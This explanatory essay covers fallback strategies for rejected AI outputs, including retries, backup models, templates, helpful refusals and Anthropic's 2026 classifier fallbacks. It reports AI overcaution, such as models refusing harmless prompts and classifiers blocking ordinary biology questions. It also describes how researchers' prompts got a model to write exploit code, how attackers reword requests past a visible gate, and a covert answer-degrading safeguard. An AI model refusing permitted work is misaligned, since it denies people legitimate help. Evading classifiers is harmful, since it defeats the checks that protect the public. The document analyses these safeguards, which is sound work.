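A system usually can't tell in advance which inputs are hard, but each rejection makes a hard input more likely. The gate rejects 94% of drafts for hard inputs and 34% for easy ones, so in this mix the chance that an input is hard rises from 10% to 23% after one rejection, 46% after two and 70% after three. With the values used earlier for good and bad outputs (1 and −10) and a template worth 0.6, the system should switch to the template after three rejected drafts. It should stop after one if the template is worth 0.9, and after five if the fallback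 is an error message worth −1. Accounting for delay and computing would lower these limits.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the best cap on attempts for programs written by language models. They generated 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and used the benchmark's own tests as the gate. They then used a longer set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. A correct program earned 1 point, the penalty for a wrong one that passed the gate ranged from 0 to 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. Even with no penalty for generating more drafts, the best cap was often five or fewer. For weak models, it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one. The fallback in this study was worth nothing, so a useful one would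 lower these caps further.

### Why real drafts differ from the calculation

The calculation assumes that drafts for the same input are independent and the gate's error rates are the same for hard and easy inputs. If a generator keeps writing the same bad sentence and the gate rejects it each time, further drafts add delay but no risk. But the gate may make more mistakes on hard inputs. Stroebl and colleagues found that problems needing more attempts were more likely to end with a wrong program that passed the tests. If the gate's miss rate on the hard input were 5% instead of 2%, unlimited retries would show a bad draft 57% of the time.

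Failures also cluster on certain inputs, as they did in the weather study. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. Based on its rates for individual problems, ten tries would solve only 61% of them, compared with 96% if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Additional judges may not catch the resulting errors. On a related set of problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted as correct by at least six of eight language models that Iyengar used as judges.

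Retrying until something passes also uses the most computing on the inputs where it helps least. If *p* is the share of good drafts for an input, the chance that *k* drafts fail and the next one succeeds is *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is highest when *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). A fourth draft, for instance, is most valuable for inputs where a quarter of drafts are good. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) uses this result to compare ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts among many inputs. Giving up on hopeless inputs can help a lot. On the hardest set of tasks, using a related model's past results to allocate attempts raised the share solved from 14% to 27%.

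But this gain almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers. Bae's conclusions cover only mathematics, code and formal proofs with programmed checks, not learned checkers or open-ended text. The study is still a reason to measure, before adding more retries, how often a text gate accepts bad drafts.

### Using a different system as the backup

Some of the best evidence on when a second attempt works comes from machine translation. Translation systems sometimes "hallucinate", producing text that has little to do with the original. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) tests a method that replaces every translation flagged by a detector with a new one from slightly altered versions of the same model. Among the flagged translations, the share of correct ones rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Most of the original failures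 were therefore chance errors that the model would not always repeat.

The detector had also flagged many correct translations, and almost all of their replacements were correct too. These false blocks did little harm because users still received a full translation.

The hardest failures to fix were translations completely detached from the original. These probably came from duplicated or nearly duplicated sentences in the training data, which would lead the model to the same output again. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) tests whether a different model does better. It mainly studies M2M, a family of translation models of several sizes that share their training data. When one M2M model hallucinated, the researchers gave the sentence to another. This corrected many translations that were stuck repeating a phrase, but detached translations often stayed wrong.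 Using a larger M2M model was not effective. The researchers also found reference translations in the training corpora that exactly matched some of the toxic hallucinations.

Two models from outside the family, ChatGPT and NLLB (a multilingual translation model with 3.3 billion parameters), worked much better. Both improved the failed translations, especially for languages with little training data, and ChatGPT almost eliminated the repeated phrases. NLLB generally translated better than ChatGPT for languages with small or medium amounts of data. A developer choosing a backup should therefore look for different training data before a larger model, and should test the backup on inputs that the main system fails.

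The backup adds delay only for rejected outputs, but the developer has to keep a second system running. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the backup during training instead. It replaces hallucinated translations with NLLB's, keeps the replacements that a detector scores as sound, and trains the main model to prefer them. If this works, fewer live requests need a backup. The developer has to check the trained model without relying on that detector, as with any generator tuned on a gate's score.

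### Repairing the rejected text

A program or a language model could correct a rejected sentence and keep most of its detail. Challa and colleagues suggest this for trivial mistakes such as missing articles and punctuation. They didn't build it into their system because it is hard to correct errors with high precision, especially errors in meaning.

An essay-correction model can edit a sentence without making it grammatical. In one test, a model given a sentence saying that it was "1 degrees fahrenheit with funnel cloud" changed "cloud" to "clouds" but left "1 degrees" alone.

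If a system showed repaired text without checking it again, the editor would have to be almost perfect. The weather gate rejected about 3,780 test responses, of which about 2,740 were actually bad. For 98% of the rejected responses to be good after repair, the editor would have to fix about 97% of the bad ones without spoiling any of the good ones.

Sending the repaired text back through the gate lowers that requirement, but the gate was trained on the generator's errors, and an editor may make different ones. For example, a language model that rewrites "with cloudy skies with snow showers" might produce a fluent sentence that omits the snow, and a grammar gate would accept it. The developer therefore needs labelled examples of the editor's output too.

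Exact rules are safer for faults with only one possible correction. A program can replace "1 degrees" with "1 degree", or "an 61 percent chance" with "a 61 percent chance", without assessing the rest of the sentence. It should apply these rules before the gate scores the text, so the gate doesn't reject a forecast for a fault they can fix.

### Templates and how to write better ones

A template removes the need for a new draft. Challa and colleagues' template, "Here's your weather forecast", is shown with a data card and is correct for any city and any weather. But on a speaker without a screen, the user would hear only the introduction.

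A quality threshold for switching to templates, like the one Dušek and colleagues proposed, is hard to apply when people disagree about quality. Their human raters agreed only moderately on overall quality, which mixes accuracy with style. A threshold works better when people can agree on the standard, such as whether the text gives the right temperature.

Instead of writing templates by hand, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *TempLM*, had the language model BART write them, in five steps:

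1. Train BART to describe data such as a restaurant's name, food and location.
2. Have it write many descriptions.
3. Replace the values with slots, so that "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant" becomes "[name] is a [food] restaurant".
4. Fill each template with other data and keep the ones that BART still finds probable.
5. Rewrite the parts that don't suit other data.

For a new restaurant, the system fills in the suitable templates and shows the version that BART rates most probable. BART only ranks these sentences, so it can't add facts to them.

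On the standard restaurant test, an automatic check found an average of six factual errors in BART's own descriptions and none in TempLM's. The difference was far greater on 54 inputs with unfamiliar names, where BART made factual errors in 83.3% of its descriptions, including calling Central Park a restaurant, and TempLM again made none. TempLM's descriptions were somewhat less fluent, however. On the standard test, they scored 61.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text, compared with 66.2 for BART's.

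The 54 inputs alone can't rule out an error rate of up to about 5%, but people can also read every template. TempLM produced about 470 for restaurants, few enough for one person to check in a day or two. The check is worth doing because about 5% of the templates still contained a fixed value, such as a particular location, where a slot should have been.

Zhang and colleagues also asked ten volunteers from a computer science department to write templates for biographies, and each wrote 11 on average in half an hour. For biographies of writers, the average volunteer's templates scored 51.3 on a measure of similarity to human-written biographies, compared with 58.8 for TempLM's. Experienced template writers might have done better. Zhang and colleagues built TempLM as a complete generator, but its templates could also serve as fallbacks, which would justify a stricter gate under the cost rule.

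### When a template fails

A template works only for requests the developer expected. For "Will it rain in London tomorrow?", the developer can write a sentence in advance with slots for the place, the date and the kind of weather. "Help me tell my sister I can't come to her wedding" has no fixed set of slots, and any sentence written in advance would be too general to help.

A template that mentions the chance of rain can't be used if the forecast service sends no figure, so the system needs another version that leaves it out. The restaurant data had only eight fields, but they occurred in 109 combinations. If the service sends a wrong figure, the template will repeat it in a grammatical sentence, and a gate that checks only grammar will let it through.

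Some templates become tiresome with repetition. In about 12% of the weather scenarios, no candidate was grammatical. At that rate, someone who asks for the forecast every day would get the fallback template about 44 times a year. Users may not mind if it gives the temperature, but a sentence that only introduces a card would soon seem mechanical. Writing several versions of the template helps, if someone checks them all.

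### Canned replies and changes of subject

Chatbots for open conversation have no data card to show, so their developers first tried fixed replies. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tested two at Facebook. One was an apology that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say". The other asked "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggested a random topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones. In the gated versions, a classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's reply, and the bot changed the subject if the classifier flagged either.

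Xu and colleagues tested the gate on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. Human judges found 55% of the bot's replies acceptable without a gate and 94.4% acceptable with the best safety classifier, which was trained on similar conversations. In ordinary chat, that gate changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, and people liked talking to the gated bot about as much as the ungated one.

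Which fixed reply people prefer is less clear. Xu and colleagues trained two further bots to produce the replies themselves, without a gate, and compared each with the original bot. Judges chose the bot trained on the apology 40% of the time, significantly less than half, and the bot trained to change the subject 46% of the time, which was not significantly less than half. Xu and colleagues conclude that changing the subject is more engaging. But that bot changed the subject in 0.0% of its replies in those conversations, so the result can't show how people react to a change of subject.

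The results for the gated bots are also inconclusive. Judges preferred the original bot, by 63% to 37%, to one that changed the subject in 8% of replies. But they were evenly split between the original and another bot that changed the subject just as often, and Xu and colleagues couldn't explain why.

Training the replies into the generator was also less safe than using a gate. The bot trained to change the subject gave acceptable replies in 75.6% of the provocative conversations, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a gate. Facebook's later chatbot BlenderBot 3 therefore still used a gate with a canned reply. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes replies that name the sensitive topic and come in several versions to avoid monotony. It also describes training the model not to give these replies in safe conversations, because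 a model that has learned a canned reply may use it too often.

### Refusals that still help

Developers have since tried to make the safe reply more useful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In training, one model scores each response for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

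Suppose the reward is the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score. A bare refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.1, a safe general answer that scores 1 and 0.6 gets 0.6, and a dangerous full answer that scores 0 and 1 gets 0, so the model learns to give the general answer. But multiplying the scores doesn't set a strict limit on risk. A slightly unsafe answer that scores 0.7 for safety and 1 for helpfulness would get 0.7, which is more than the safe general answer gets.

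Yuan and colleagues compare replies to a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered it in full but refused a more suspiciously worded version. GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to write a checklist for the supplier. In tests on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the researchers found that the new training made models more helpful and their remaining safety failures less severe. A comparison of two models that differed only in safety training supports this.

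A gate that rejects a finished answer can't write a more general version. A generator has to produce another draft, and the gate has to check it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead adjusts the model's internal activations while the model writes. The model still refuses the same requests, but it explains the refusal and offers constructive alternatives.

User studies mostly support these changes. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or redirected them. A review of user studies in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) finds that people generally prefer refusals that include explanations and alternatives.

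The most detailed evidence comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 480 people each rated eight chatbot replies. Before each reply, they read a question and a harmless or malicious reason for asking it. The replies were a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a suggestion of a safer topic, a vague partial answer, or a full answer. Among the replies that withheld information, people liked the partial answer best. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with the flat refusal. The reason for asking made almost no difference.

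These ratings measure how people feel about a reply, which is only part of its value. Participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with malicious intentions, so a developer can't use their preferences to decide what is safe. The partial answers were also deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. In real use, someone might think such an answer was complete. Including a note about what was left out would avoid this, but the study didn't test that.

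A model that writes its own refusals can also make errors, by refusing harmless prompts or answering harmful ones unsafely. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on harmless prompts that sound risky. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of them, and these rates were almost unrelated to how often the models complied with harmful prompts. Airavata, which refused most often, still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones.

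A mistaken refusal can offend. Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a prompt expressing pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. A fixed message stating only that the system couldn't produce an answer avoids accusing the user of anything, so for someone with a harmless question it is safer than a badly judged explanation, though no more useful.

### Conditions for using a template

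A template is the right replacement for a rejected output when four conditions hold:

1. The system already has the data that answer the request, and has checked that they are complete.
2. The template, with any card beside it, answers the main question on the device the person is using.
3. People have read every template and tried it with unusual values, such as a temperature of 1 degree or an empty field.
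4. The template is wrong much less often than the gate lets bad outputs through.

The fourth condition depends on how many users get the template. With the weather gate and one draft per request, a template that was wrong more than 1.6% of the time would produce more bad answers than the gate lets through.

When these conditions hold, the system can use the template after the first rejection if the template is nearly as good as a generated answer, or after two or three rejections if the template leaves out a lot of detail. If the data are missing, the system should tell the user which part it can't answer. For open-ended requests, it can try a few more drafts or a backup model trained on different data. If those fail too, it should say that it has no answer to show and suggest something it can do. Some developers instead pass the request to a less capable model, which can answer questions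 that no template covers but makes its own errors.

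## Falling back to a weaker model: Anthropic's Claude models in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At launch, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic offered Fable 5's underlying model, with some of these safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.

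The classifiers check the model's output, the user's request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. A classifier that checks requests has to predict whether the answer would be harmful, so it can reject a request that Fable 5 would have answered harmlessly.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer certain this was enough, because well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous research and the new models could do more real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous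 virus.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concludes that Mythos 5 can't replace most of the world-class experts a team would need to develop a new biological weapon. But it calls this judgement much less clear than it was for earlier models, and says the model may be able to replace such experts in a few areas.

Harmful biology is hard to separate from useful biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to stop. Teaching a classifier such distinctions would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic blocked almost all biology at first and planned to block less later. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, as they could before the launch, and everyone else got the stronger model sooner.

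Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this kind of strictness a "safety margin". The classifiers block requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

According to Anthropic's launch page, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The 0.05% that some aggregators give instead is the refusal rate of the two-stage gate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it is measured per request rather than per session. If every request had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions with 100 requests would contain a flag.

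### Harmless questions and the value of the fallback

An average over all sessions is a poor guide to what a biology student experiences. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). A day later, the same question got a normal answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the overblocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

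A small test from the first weeks, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
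| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

The test has no named author and used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample. It is still strong evidence that the gate blocked most high-school biology questions, because a gate that blocked only half of them would almost never block 15 in a row. The apparent difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance.

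If the classifier should block only harmful questions, all 43 blocks were errors, because the questions were harmless. But Anthropic had intended to send most biology and chemistry questions to Opus, so the classifier was mostly following its rules. A better classifier trained on the same rules would have blocked the same questions.

In this test, the user got an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from the evaluation company Vals AI with and without the fallback on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's gate rejected, and 55.6% when every rejection counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore gave about 40% of the correct answers in the first case.

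Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. Fable 5's overall score, including those fallbacks, was only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8's, which suggests a typical user loses little when the weaker model answers. The loss is probably greater on long, complex tasks, where Anthropic says Fable 5's lead is largest. Those tasks also give the classifiers more text to flag.

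### How a weaker model differs from a template

A template is a safe replacement because people have checked its wording, whereas a reply from Opus 4.8 is unchecked and may contain mistakes or help someone with a harmful request. Anthropic accepts Opus 4.8 as a fallback because it is less able to help an attacker than Fable 5 is.

The cost rule needs a small change to allow for this, because the fallback now has one value for harmless requests and another for harmful ones. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmless. For a harmless request, the strong model's answer is worth *G* and the weak model's is worth *W*. For a harmful request, they are worth *B* and *V*, both negative. The gate should use the weaker model when

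(1 − *p*) / *p* > (*G* − *W*) / (*V* − *B*)

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. The right side is what a harmless user loses by getting the weaker model, divided by the harm the switch prevents.

Suppose *G* is 1, *W* is 0.9, *B* is −1,000 and *V* is −100. The gate should then switch models if the odds of harm are above 1 in 9,000. If the only alternative is a refusal, worth −1 to a harmless user and 0 for a harmful request, the gate should refuse only if the odds are above 1 in 500. A refusal prevents more harm, but harmless users lose so much less from a switch to the weaker model that the threshold for switching should be 18 times lower.

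If the weaker model could help an attacker as much as the stronger one, *V* would equal *B* and switching would prevent no harm. Anthropic faced a case close to this in June. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code.

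Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By the formula, blocking these answers prevents little harm, since the fallback model could produce them too. Anthropic argues for a wide margin of blocked requests around the dangerous ones because most jailbreaks are narrow, so someone who gets through the outer part of that margin still doesn't reach the dangerous capabilities.

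The best fallback can also differ by topic. Anthropic later replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 for flagged biology requests, because Opus 5 is capable but lacks Fable 5's ability in biology. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 still go to Opus 4.8, as do those to Opus 5.

Other companies handle flagged text differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. The aim is to give a vulnerable user a better answer, so the replacement model doesn't have to be less capable. Google's adjustable Gemini filter, described at the start, returns an empty response, so the developer has to arrange any fallback.

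### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that users could not see. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activations, rather than fall back to another model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, gives Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

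Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up competitors that might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. Hiding the safeguard allowed Anthropic to make it narrower and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

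A notice helps an attacker, who can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. If the gate is hidden, the attacker can't easily tell which wording worked. If a gate misses 5% of harmful wordings and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a gate that misses only about 0.26% of harmful wordings, and a threshold that strict would block many more harmless requests.

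Each false positive does more damage if the user doesn't know about it. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the question, use another model or report the mistake. Without a notice, a researcher might spend days on a deliberately weakened answer or publish a benchmark score that understates the model's ability. Hiding the safeguard also made Anthropic's claim of few false positives hard to check, because the affected users didn't know to complain.

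Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

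Some objections remained after Anthropic made the safeguard visible. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while limiting others who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### The August update and the missing miss rate

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, while requests about virology, toxicology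 and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

The 85% reduction counts both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so it doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose users send 100,000 biology requests, of which 20 are harmful, and the old classifier reroutes 95,000 to the weaker model, including all 20. A new classifier with 85% fewer fallbacks reroutes 14,250. Those could include all 20 harmful requests or only 10 of them, and the reduction would still be 85%.

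Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but doesn't say how often. The miss rate could have stayed the same if the update mainly unblocked topics that are useless to an attacker, such as how natural selection works. But Anthropic warns that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Such a disguise was of little use when the old classifier blocked nearly all biology, but the new one allows more kinds of harmless request that an attacker can imitate.

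Anthropic could measure the change by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publishing the share that each catches. It has published both a false positive rate and a catch rate for another system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after answering. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5's ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This system monitors conversations and doesn't withhold answers, and the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which may be wrong. Still, the result shows how many potentially harmful conversations the system misses when its false positive rate is kept that low.

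Later statements describe the August result differently. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the next version, says the safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, while the August announcement applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks. Both can be true only if fallbacks on other biology requests were a very small share of the total or also fell by about 85%.

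The same page reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and elsewhere describes this as 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. A request that the old rules correctly blocked can now go through, which lowers the number of interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the model's cybersecurity safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

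### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic has extended fallbacks to its Opus models, with different rules for each. The table is based on two Anthropic help pages as they stood in October 2026, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
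| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Developing frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning (distillation) | An Opus model answers | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the version released in November keeps the two main routes, sending flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

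On Fable 5 and 5.1 and on Opus 5 and 5.5, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the classifiers check the whole conversation, which still contains the flagged request. A web page or file that the user never read can also cause a fallback.

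Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model. Developers who build on Claude have to turn on fallbacks themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that every call to the model needs this setting, including calls from retry buttons and subagents. Without it, a flagged call returns a refusal.

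The classifiers can also stop an answer partway through. With the built-in fallback for developers, the text already sent stays in place and the weaker model continues from there. This avoids wasting the partial answer, but the classifiers can't withhold text the user has already seen.

At launch, a request blocked before the model had written anything was free. Since September, Anthropic has charged for such requests if the biology, distillation or language-model classifiers flagged them. It says that this disrupts coordinated attacks and that these classifiers have the lowest false positive rates. Requests blocked by the cybersecurity classifiers are still free if no output has appeared. If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the user pays for the input and the text already written. The user also pays for the weaker model's answer at that model's rate, but receives a credit for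 part of the cost of switching.

Charging for blocked requests makes it more expensive to probe a visible gate, but people whose harmless requests are blocked pay too. Security teams and life scientists can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for access with looser safeguards. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request, and a classifier that uses only the text can't distinguish them. Verifying who sent it allows the gate to block fewer legitimate requests without missing more harmful ones.
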